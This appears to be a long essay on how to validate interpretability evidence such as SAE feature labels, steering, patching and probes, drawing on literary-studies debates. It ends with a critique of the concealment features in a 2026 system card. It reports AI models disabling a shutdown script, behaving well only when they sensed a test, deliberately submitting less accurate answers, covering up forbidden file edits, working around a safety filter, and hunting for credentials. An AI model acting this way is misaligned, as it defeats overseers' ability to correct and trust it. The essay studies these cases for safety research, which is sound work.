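| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the "self-disclaimer" feature made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). The label describes the text on which the feature is active, but it wrongly predicts the effect of steering.

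These doses are large. An activation vector in one of Qwen's replies typically has a length of about 840, so adding 500 changes it by about 60%. A standard check for garbled text found nothing wrong with the replies at +500, but only 12 of the 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A researcher who relied on the standard check could have reported the philosopher's voice without noticing the repetition.

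A similar feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B is a clearer example. Turning it down reduced disclaimers from 97% of replies to 61%, as its label would suggest, but also made the model write as "we" in every reply, which the label gave no reason to expect. Most of these replies were as fluent as normal ones. A search through 50 Qwen features found no others that switched the model's style while keeping its text coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say this is because interventions large enough to change Qwen's style had already degraded its text.

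They also found that a single feature can look unimportant when it isn't. When they suppressed any one of three Qwen features about philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three at once, it sometimes produced the outline of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. So if an ablation changes nothing, other features may have compensated for it.

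The controls make this result more convincing. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts when the three features were pushed down together, but in only 6 of 2,400 when the researchers disturbed the activations by the same amount in random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 texts. The random disturbances still reduced the variety of the model's words by a third, and some of the other sets reduced it more. If the researchers had compared the results only with the undisturbed model, they would have attributed to the three features some damage that almost any large push would cause.

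### Comparing features with simpler methods

If a feature's label describes what it does, increasing the feature's activation should be a good way to get more of the labelled concept in the model's output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*. For each layer they studied, they took 500 concepts from the automatically generated labels of SAE features. They then tested each steering method by using it to work a concept into the models' replies to ordinary instructions.

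A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent, helpful reply scores 0 if it ignores the concept and 1.5 if it includes it weakly.

The benchmark also measured how well a method detects a concept, scored as the chance that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

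| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is a simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE features at both tasks, but unlike them, it needs labelled examples.

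The last two rows matter most for judging labels. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept greatly improved detection but not steering. So a failed steering test counts against the claim that a feature produces the concept, but is weak evidence about whether the feature responds to it. The low scores also fit Girrbach and Akata's claim that features are themes and not directions for steering, but Wu and colleagues attribute the scores partly to the automatic labels, which tend to pick out particular words and miss abstract ideas. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

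Later work improved on these results by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave each feature an input score, based on the text that activates it, and an output score, based on its effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered the model much better. Those with only a high input score were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant.

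Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, matched features to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose the best strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out the check on output made only a modest difference, so some labels chosen from activation do predict steering. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so the result doesn't show how far to trust an ordinary label.

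### Effects created by the intervention

Researchers can also intervene by activation patching, which means copying part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one layer's activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that layer probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

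Researchers have also patched single directions, often after training a search to find one with the desired effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't use. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and

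output = 0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

We can now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 3, but only along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (3, 0, 3). They differ by 2 in the first number and 0 in the second, so patching along this diagonal adds 1 to each. The patched activation is (4, 1, 3), and the output is 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would produce. Yet the patch didn't change the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. It used the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which does affect the output but is normally 0.

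The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary". A search found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, but replacing that layer's whole activation did not reduce the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%, though removing that part should have made no difference. A direction elsewhere in the network, which other evidence supported, kept most of its effect in the same test.

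According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. That seems right, so failing this test is a reason for suspicion but not a disproof. SAE features are also less exposed to the illusion, because training selects them for reconstructing activations rather than for their effect on the output. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and reports the one that produces lies reintroduces some selection for that effect.

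### Matching a network to an algorithm

In a more ambitious test, researchers check whether a network works like a simple algorithm. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might record whether the giver was named first or second and choose the other name. Researchers train a map that translates the network's activations into this recorded value. They then swap the value between two sentences and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. If it nearly always does, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

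In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this conclusion is uninformative if the map is unrestricted, because under fairly weak assumptions any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that the activations keep all the information about the input and that each possible output has some activation that produces it. An unrestricted map can then recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's steps, and return an activation that produces the required answer.

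The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On the task with the two names, they got a 100% match between the algorithm and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, gave a near-perfect match only once the model had been fully trained.

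Limiting the maps to linear ones therefore helps a great deal and may have little downside. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly. Steering a single SAE feature is also a linear intervention, so the 2025 proof does not directly count against it.

Linear maps can also mislead, though. *Parasite Features* reports a search in Pythia 1B for the absurd rule that a woman takes a plural verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a direction that behaved as if the rule were real. This direction combined one that separates men from women with an unrelated one that controls whether verbs are plural.

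A more realistic case involved adding two-digit numbers. Other researchers had suggested that a model might store whether to carry a one. In Llama 3.1, the search found a place where swapping this value changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the theory predicts. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Llama hardly relied on the dimensions the search had found, although it may have compensated for their loss.

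The paper speculates that an SAE could also combine two unrelated directions in one feature. Suppose a feature is active when a model reads that someone is testing it, and increasing the feature's activation makes the model lie. The SAE might have combined a direction for tests with a direction for lies, so these results wouldn't show that being tested makes the model lie.

### What a good intervention test contains

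Take the invented "lying" feature again, and suppose a researcher thinks that a model uses it to lie. A rival label is "falsehood", which would cover honest mistakes too. The researcher prepares 100 conversations in which the model has a reason to lie about its work and 100 plain factual questions. Before running anything, the researcher writes down a prediction: switching the feature off will at least halve the lies and leave the factual answers alone. The results might look like this:

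| Condition | Lies about its work, out of 100 | Wrong factual answers, out of 100 | Garbled replies, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Feature off | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Feature at the 99th percentile of its normal strength | 38 | 5 | 1 |
| Control features off, one at a time (average of 20) | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Random directions, same size of change (average of 20) | 21 | 5 | 1 |

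Such results would be good evidence that the model uses the feature to lie in situations like these, because the dose stays within the normal range and neither the controls nor the random directions have the same effect. If raising the feature had increased the wrong factual answers from 4 to 25, "falsehood" would be the better label. If the lies had fallen only from 20 to 14, chance could easily explain the drop. If nothing had changed, the researcher should switch off related features together before concluding that this one is irrelevant. None of these results would show that the model intends to deceive.

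The control features should be about as active as the one under test, since switching off a barely active feature would prove nothing. The prompts should also vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering can change with the input or the wording of the prompt, and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. An average could hide this variation. If switching the feature off prevents lies about failed tests but causes lies about deadlines, the total number of lies may hardly change.

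Besides garbled text and wrong answers, tests should measure how far steering one feature changes the others, as *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does. If switching off a feature labelled "lying" also switches off features for the user's instructions, the model may report its work honestly only because those instructions no longer give it a reason to hide anything.

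## Distant reading and the return to the texts

Researchers can score labels, switch features off and count garbled replies without reading a whole conversation. They often have little choice, because there are so many features and so much text. Literary scholars have argued since 2000 about what anyone may conclude from texts that nobody has read, and some later wrote procedures for returning to the texts.

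### The case for distance

The literary historian Franco Moretti coined the term "distant reading" in a 2000 essay, *Conjectures on World Literature*. He argued that close reading limits scholars to a very small number of books. In *Graphs, Maps, Trees* (2005), he wrote that even a large canon of 200 novels would be less than 1% of the 20,000 or 30,000 published in nineteenth-century Britain, and that reading all the published novels at one a day would take about a century.

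Moretti also thought distance was useful in itself. Some patterns are larger than a book, such as the rise and fall of a genre, and some are smaller, such as a plot device that turns up in hundreds of stories. To see either kind, a scholar has to ignore most of each book.

Moretti's argument carries over well to questions about how a model behaves in general. If a developer wants to know whether a model flatters users more this month than last, they can't find out from any single conversation. But safety reports also make claims about what a model was doing in one particular conversation, and his argument gives no reason to skip reading that conversation, which usually takes a person an hour or so.

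His first version of distant reading didn't involve computers, either. He proposed to build on other scholars' studies of their own national literatures, so those scholars had read the books even if he hadn't. When a program fits an SAE and a language model writes the labels, quite possibly nobody has read any of the text.

### How a program "reads"

Binder (2016), in *Alien Reading*, objects to the idea that a topic model reads. The model performs billions of arithmetic operations that have little in common with anything a person could do with a text. He compares its output to the slip of paper from a fortune-telling machine.

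The output can still look like understanding. Binder ran MALLET on David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* and got a topic that began "passions passion pleasure person love pride object hatred humility". Anyone who has studied Hume will recognise his account of the passions in these words, but only because they already know it.

Binder also thinks LDA suits some kinds of writing better than others. Its inventors tried it on news agency stories, and Blei later used scientific and legal journals. These texts are mostly prose in standard spelling, written to convey information. Scientists in particular tend to reuse the established term for a thing, much more than poets do, so their choice of words follows closely from their subject, as LDA assumes.

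One of his examples comes from Lisa Marie Rhody, who ran a topic model on poems. One topic began "death life heart dead long world blood earth". Rhody interpreted it as the language of elegy and used it to bring out elegiac qualities in African American poets' poems that are not explicitly about death. Someone who had labelled the topic "death" would probably have treated those poems as mistakes.

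Binder wants scholars to keep using these programs, but to remember how strange the method is and to study its biases as well as its results. The same advice seems sound for features. A label in ordinary English makes it easy to assume that the network's categories match those of English speakers, and a labeller may dismiss as noise the passages that would correct this assumption.

### Surveying the whole model

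Goldstone and Underwood had a more practical worry about drawing conclusions from a single topic. Their Italian topic became less common in *PMLA* after the mid-twentieth century, which suggests that the journal was quoting less Italian. But a word can be prominent in several topics. If another Italian topic had grown as the first shrank, the conclusion would be false. They therefore say that interpreters need to survey the whole model.

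To make this manageable, Underwood drew his 150 topics as a network, linking topics that tended to appear in the same articles. The two scholars warn against taking the picture too seriously, because it leaves out weaker connections and small adjustments can produce a differently shaped network from the same data.

This rule matters even more for SAEs than for topic models because of feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. Suppose a developer retrains a model and finds that its "deception" feature is active half as often as before. The model may have become more honest, or narrower features for forged documents and false excuses may now be active instead. A researcher can't check millions of features, but could check the hundred whose directions are closest to that of the "deception" feature, and those that are usually active alongside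 it. Any claim that deception has fallen should be based on the whole group of features.

### Da's dilemma

In *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*, the literary scholar Nan Da (2019) attacks the use of statistics on literature more generally. She argues that the field's robust findings are obvious, while "what is not obvious is not robust". She attributes this to a mismatch between the statistical tools and literature, so she does not expect an easy fix. Her article also reports attempts to reproduce several published studies.

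Schmidt, who had criticised topic models himself six years earlier, replied in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique* (2019). He welcomes replication but thinks that Da's was careless. Three of his examples show what he means:

- Matthew Jockers and Gabi Kirilloff had studied which verbs novelists use with "he" and "she". Da said that they had presented a non-result as a finding. Schmidt points out that one of her tables swaps the labels, so that "she killed" and "he wept" appear as the stereotypes. When he ran a standard test with a correction for the number of words, 81% of the words showed a significant difference.
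- Andrew Piper had plotted Augustine's *Confessions* according to its word frequencies. Da said that he should have rescaled the frequencies, and her plots looked very different from his. Schmidt replies that the textbook she cites leaves this choice to the researcher. When he tried her scaling, he got something that looked "more or less" like Piper's original.
- Da tested Goldstone and Underwood's topic model by removing 1% of the articles. Schmidt objects that she used different software, which estimates topics by another method, and apparently did not tune its settings. Her topics may have been incoherent because her model was worse.

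These replies weaken Da's evidence more than her dilemma. In a large collection, even a tiny difference in the use of a verb can be statistically significant, so the 81% doesn't show that the differences matter. Schmidt also compared the *Confessions* plots by eye, and he jokes that other readers might find his completely unlike Piper's.

Schmidt has a better argument against the dilemma itself. Da claims that the existing studies are full of errors and also that they show computational methods cannot produce anything worthwhile about literature. Schmidt doubts that anyone could defend both claims. If the studies are so bad, they tell us little about what good ones could find.

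A single finding that is both robust and surprising would also be a counterexample, and Goldstone and Underwood offer a candidate. They thought that a topic headed "literary literature" might belong to the older years of *PMLA*, but in both of their models it was fairly recent and associated with debates about which works belong in the canon. They also found that the word "structure" came into fashion in the 1940s, at least a decade before structuralism is supposed to have reached literary studies. This result is less secure because the "structure" topic appeared in only one of the models. Both findings are modest but not obvious.

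An obvious result can be useful too. If an SAE trained on a large language model had no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or anything else that people often write about, nobody would trust what it showed about secrecy. But researchers go wrong when they use success on obvious cases to support a surprising claim they have not checked separately.

### SAE probes against simpler methods

For interpretability, Da's dilemma becomes the practical question of whether looking inside a model reveals anything that its behaviour, or a simpler method, would not. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, put sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to this test on a task where they expected SAEs to help.

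The researchers trained probes on a language model's activations. A probe is a classifier that predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers collected 113 such questions and tried to answer them from the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

For the SAE version, they ran the activations through an SAE and picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. They then trained a simple classifier on those features alone. They hoped that features, being closer to concepts, would help when the training examples were few or unreliable. The five rival methods used the original activations and ranged from logistic regression, which gives each number in the activation a weight, to small neural networks.

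Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have given the SAEs an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore picked whichever method did best on a separate set of examples, and only then evaluated it on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the results.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of SAE probes |
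|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse; chosen for 14 of the 113 questions |
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | "Yes" texts made up from 5% to 95% of the examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training answers were flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
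| New kinds of text | Translated the texts, altered names and so on, for 8 questions | Often worse than logistic regression |

A feature can work well on one kind of text and poorly on another. One labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the phrase was tested in 15 other languages, the feature was less active in all of them than in English, and it did not activate in French. A probe that relied on this feature would therefore have worked well only while the text was in English.

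Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at why an earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used one dataset and took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni's team took the highest strengths on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a sensible way to use the whole text too, so most of the apparent advantage had come from weak baselines.

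Exploring the features produced more interesting results. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known test collection had marked as grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority verdict differed from the official answer on 25%. Another feature, mainly active on punctuation, separated ChatGPT's writing from people's surprisingly well. In the collection these texts came from, ChatGPT's tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Someone who trained a detector on the collection might have believed that it recognised ChatGPT's style when it was relying on how the texts ended.

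The researchers noticed both problems through the SAE and later discovered that logistic regression could find them too. They count this against SAEs, and they are right if the question is whether SAEs are necessary. But a method that leads people to look in the right place has some value even if another method could have done so. This fits Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are better for discovery than for detecting known concepts.

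Kantamneni and colleagues do not dismiss SAEs altogether. Probing is only a stand-in for usefulness, and they allow that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe little advantage. Still, a safety report that uses a feature to detect deception should include a plain classifier's results on the same conversations.

### Two laboratories change direction

Results like these contributed to a change of plan at Google DeepMind by the end of 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for safety, using whatever method solved them. Nanda, Engels and Rajamanoharan had also worked on the probing study, so the announcement is not independent support for it.

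Their two broad reasons are that rapid progress in AI had brought new opportunities and problems, and that they had looked back at the field's successes and failures. They now think the strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact. One lesson was that researchers can easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had measured success by how accurately a given number of active features could rebuild the activations. The accuracy improved, but they did not know what a lower error meant for understanding a model. They learned much more from trying to use SAEs for probing and for making models forget dangerous knowledge, though the results were mostly disappointing. Complete understanding still looked very far off. They still thought SAEs were good for finding unexpected things inside models, but not good enough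 to justify so much of the field's effort.

Nanda and colleagues give two examples that support opposite conclusions about the value of examining a model's internals. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it would shut down before finishing them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team explained this apparent self-preservation without examining any activations. They read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

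In the other example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The tests alone would have been falsely reassuring. The 8% may not be accurate either, since weakening that direction could also have weakened something else, such as the model's caution. SAE features did no better here than simpler steering directions.

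Some readers disliked the new approach. A commenter on the announcement doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would be useful, and worried that researchers who demand quick results will miss important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues reply that this may be true and that some researchers should keep following their curiosity. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

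This is a fair warning about how to fund a science, but a weaker objection to comparing methods when someone is making a particular claim. A reader who wants to know whether a model lied doesn't care which method is deeper, and a simpler method that gives the same answer is extra evidence for that answer.

Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote SAEs, announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but had moved over the previous year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

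Lindsey emphasises how much current safety work needs interpretability. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. His team had also grown more worried that people would soon be unable to learn enough from what models write.

Some researchers still hold the older ambition. Cammarata, who studies neurons directly, thinks the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared. If he is right, the laboratories lowered their aims just as the larger goal was becoming achievable.

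### What models no longer write down

In the shutdown case, Gemini's written reasoning explained its behaviour. This works only if a model writes down the reasoning that matters, and newer models seem to do so less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

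The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has seen the same trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. So the case against relying only on a model's output was stronger in December 2026 than when Kantamneni's team ran their tests.

In some cases, looking inside a model has already added to what its outputs showed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model believed someone was testing it when it had not said so. They then supported these findings with independent methods. Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. After examining the neurons, they concluded that most of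 the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though a lower score on questions about hacking suggests that it is gone.

The need for internal evidence does not make that evidence any better, though. An AISI report from May 2026 concluded that current oversight methods are likely to erode and that new ones are not yet mature enough to compensate. Researchers often check a feature's label by comparing the feature's activity with the model's output and behaviour. If models write down less of their reasoning, there will be less to compare it with, just when people want to rely on features more.

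### A protocol for going back to the texts

Humanists who kept using topic models needed a way to interpret them that did not depend on one person's impressions. One of the most thorough methods came from WhatEvery1Says, a project led by the literary scholar Alan Liu at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that used topic models to study how newspapers and other media discuss the humanities. Its interpretation protocol is a set of modules in which readers work from the whole model back to the articles and record their observations along the way.

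The protocol does not cover neural networks, so what follows is an adaptation. Suppose a model praised a hopeless business plan while a feature labelled "flattery" was active, and the developer wants to report that the model was flattering the user.

Readers of a topic model begin by looking at all of it, noting which topics are large, which go together and which make no sense. In the business plan example, researchers would list the most active features in the conversation before concentrating on "flattery". If "business advice", "encouragement" and "polite refusal" were all more active than "flattery", the researchers should report that. They should also report any strongly active features that nobody could label, since leaving them out makes the explanation look more complete than it is.

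**A single topic.** The next module covers one topic, its words and the articles in which it is prominent. For a feature, the equivalent is to read whole conversations, not just the highlighted phrases, and to include conversations where the feature activates at different strengths, as for any label. For example, a compliment on page one may look like flattery until the reader sees the criticism on page three.

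A topic that is common in articles about the humanities may be equally common in journalism generally, so the project compared its articles with others collected without regard to the humanities. Researchers could do the same with conversations. Suppose a component labelled "flattery" is active in 60 of 100 conversations in which users complained of flattery. If it is also active in 50 of 100 random conversations, it probably responds to something ordinary, such as politeness. If it is active in only 4 of the random ones, the label looks much more plausible.

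A random sample can mislead when the suspicious conversations share a subject. If most of the complaints came from people with business plans, a feature for business talk would also be common in the suspicious conversations and rare in random ones. The researchers would need another 100 conversations for comparison, also about business plans, in which the model gave frank advice.

**Collaborative reading.** In this module, several people read the same material and compare their interpretations. For the model's conversations, they should decide separately which ones contain flattery before they discuss them. Their raw agreement can be deceptive when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two people read 100 conversations and each finds flattery in 10, but they agree on only 2 of these. They also agree that 82 contain none, so they agree on 84 of the 100. If they had each picked 10 at random, they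 would have agreed on 82 on average. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Perfect agreement would give 1, so these two people barely agree on what counts as flattery. They should settle on a definition before anyone tests whether the feature detects flattery.

The protocol ends with a written report of the interpretation and the evidence for it. For a feature, the report should include the passages that readers examined, the labels they rejected and any disagreements that remained. It should also separate what they observed ("the feature was active in 60 of 100 conversations") from what they inferred ("the model was flattering the user").

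The collaborative reading alone takes 20 hours of work if two people spend six minutes on each of 100 conversations. Nobody could do that for millions of features, but a safety report usually cites only a few. A group can also follow every step of the protocol and still agree on a bad label. The protocol's main advantage is that someone outside the group can see where the label came from and dispute it.

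### Evidence that other people can criticise

Schmidt wanted public evidence that people could challenge using what they already knew about the subject, as they could with the "Istanbul" chart but not with a topic model.

The dispute over Da's article shows how much difference open evidence makes. Da could attempt her replications because other scholars had published their methods and much of their data. Schmidt could check the code she put online, and he complained that some was missing. He accused her of giving the topic model reweighted word counts, which would have been an odd choice. Goldstone read the same code and pointed out a setting that made the code use raw frequencies. Schmidt then added a correction to his post.

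This can't happen with a feature in a closed model. If a system card says that a "flattery" feature was active, an outsider can't run the model, look up the feature or read the passages that activate it less strongly. Publishing the method helps somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained natural language autoencoders for popular open models, so anyone can find out how often the technique produces made-up claims. But outsiders still can't check what it revealed about Claude Opus 4.6.

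A developer can keep its model private and still publish much of what a critic would need. For each feature that a report relies on, the developer could print the conversation under discussion, with private details removed, and a random selection of passages that activate the feature at several strengths. It could also state how many features the researchers searched and what a simpler method found. Readers would not need to understand SAEs to use this material. A nurse could say whether a vague answer about a dose was evasive or just cautious in the usual way, and an accountant could say whether an odd ledger entry was fraud or a routine correction.

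Some checks require access to the model itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how well people oversee AI agents. They could also draw fresh passages for each feature named in a system card and label the features without seeing Anthropic's labels. If the labels differed, Anthropic could publish both sets along with the passages.

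## A worked example: the "concealment" features in Anthropic's April 2026 system card

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. On rare occasions, early versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. Anthropic reports that SAE features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, and concludes that those versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The card has a long section on "white-box" methods, which look inside the model, so readers can check much of this reasoning.

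### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's sentence joins a claim that certain features were active to a claim about what the model was aware of, which is an attitude claim, the strongest of the four kinds. The card's summary describes three cover-ups:

- The model came across an answer by a method that its instructions ruled out. Instead of reporting this, it tried to solve the problem itself, and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate.
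- It found a way to change files that it had no permission to edit, and arranged for the change to leave no trace in the records.
- A safety filter blocked one of its steps. It agreed that the block was appropriate, then tried to get the same result in a disguised way.

The third case doesn't fit the conclusion very well. In the white-box section, Anthropic examines what is apparently the same episode. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as the model planned its workaround, although it wrote nothing about hiding anything. But when a second method turned activations into short English texts, these described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed that the model was getting round a check, "not that it thinks circumvention is wrong".

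The two passages can perhaps be reconciled, since people sometimes know they are being evasive and think they have good reason to be. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that secrecy features had been active while, on Anthropic's reading, the model considered its action acceptable. Anthropic is also more cautious in the white-box section about a related episode in which the model searched for login credentials, writing that neither method gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong.

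### Where the labels came from

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through one snapshot of the model. It worked from a predetermined list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). For each concept, an automated system built sets of contrasting texts, which Anthropic used to identify the matching features.

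Choosing concepts in advance was a good precaution, but Anthropic also added features that its researchers had noticed while investigating individual transcripts, and it doesn't say which group the concealment features belonged to. A feature first noticed in a cover-up is bound to be active in that cover-up, so it would count as evidence only if it were active in other cover-ups too.

Anthropic then used the features to monitor training. It recorded each feature's highest activation on each transcript and flagged transcripts where this exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the feature was active for ordinary reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. Researchers then read the most worrying groups themselves.

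The table applies the checks from earlier sections to the concealment features. Someone may still have done a check marked "Not reported", since even a 244-page card leaves things out.

| Check | Status | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the labels arose | Partly done | How it found the features, but not who or what wrote each label |
| Show examples | Partly done | The strongest passages for each feature, and the words it makes more likely, but no weaker passages |
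| Measure false alarms | Partly done | It removed some by sorting the transcripts, but gives no numbers |
| Measure missed cases | Not reported | No figure for cover-ups in which the features stayed inactive |
| Give the number of features searched | Not reported | A limit for each feature, but no total |
| Judge transcripts blind | Not reported | Nothing on whether reviewers knew the feature's label |
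| Repeat with another SAE or a randomised network | Not reported | Results from one SAE |
| Change the feature and observe the output | Partly done | Steering of a related feature, but not of the concealment features in the cover-ups |
| Go back to the texts | Done inside Anthropic | Researchers read the transcripts; the public sees excerpts |
| Compare with a simpler method | Not reported | A separate monitoring system also found cover-ups, but there is no comparison |

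Without a figure for missed cases, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much evidence a feature's inactivity provides. In the episode with the leaked answer, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed it, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the exposure was accidental. In a different episode, the English texts mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for graders was active. This time Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Both judgements may well be right, as each has some support from the rest of the transcript.

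The labels may also have become less accurate as training continued. Anthropic apparently used the SAE on several early versions of the model, but found that the effects of individual features often changed later in training. A label that fitted one version would need to be checked again on the version that misbehaved.

### Steering in both directions

Anthropic did run experiments on a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", which was active while the model hunted for credentials. It turned the feature up or down and had the model continue the same transcript many times. Turning the feature down reduced the hunting, as the model stuck to ordinary ways of doing the task. Turning it up also led to less hunting, not more as one might expect, because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

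Anthropic thinks that a small increase in such a feature makes a forbidden idea more prominent, while a large increase also brings in the idea's bad connotations, which can trigger a refusal. In some other settings, small increases did make bad behaviour more common. To support its explanation, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with those of many emotions. The ten most similar were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Each of those three had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

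That is more than chance would typically produce. If each activation had 10,000 numbers, two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. But the overlap with any one of these emotions accounts for only 0.13², or 1.7%, of the feature's squared length. The feature is mostly about something else, and the link to guilt and refusal remains a plausible guess.

If the concealment features work the same way, their activity is hard to interpret. A strongly active "concealment" feature could be helping the model hide something, or it could mean the model was close to refusing. Only steering those features would show which is true, and Anthropic reports no such experiment for the cover-ups.

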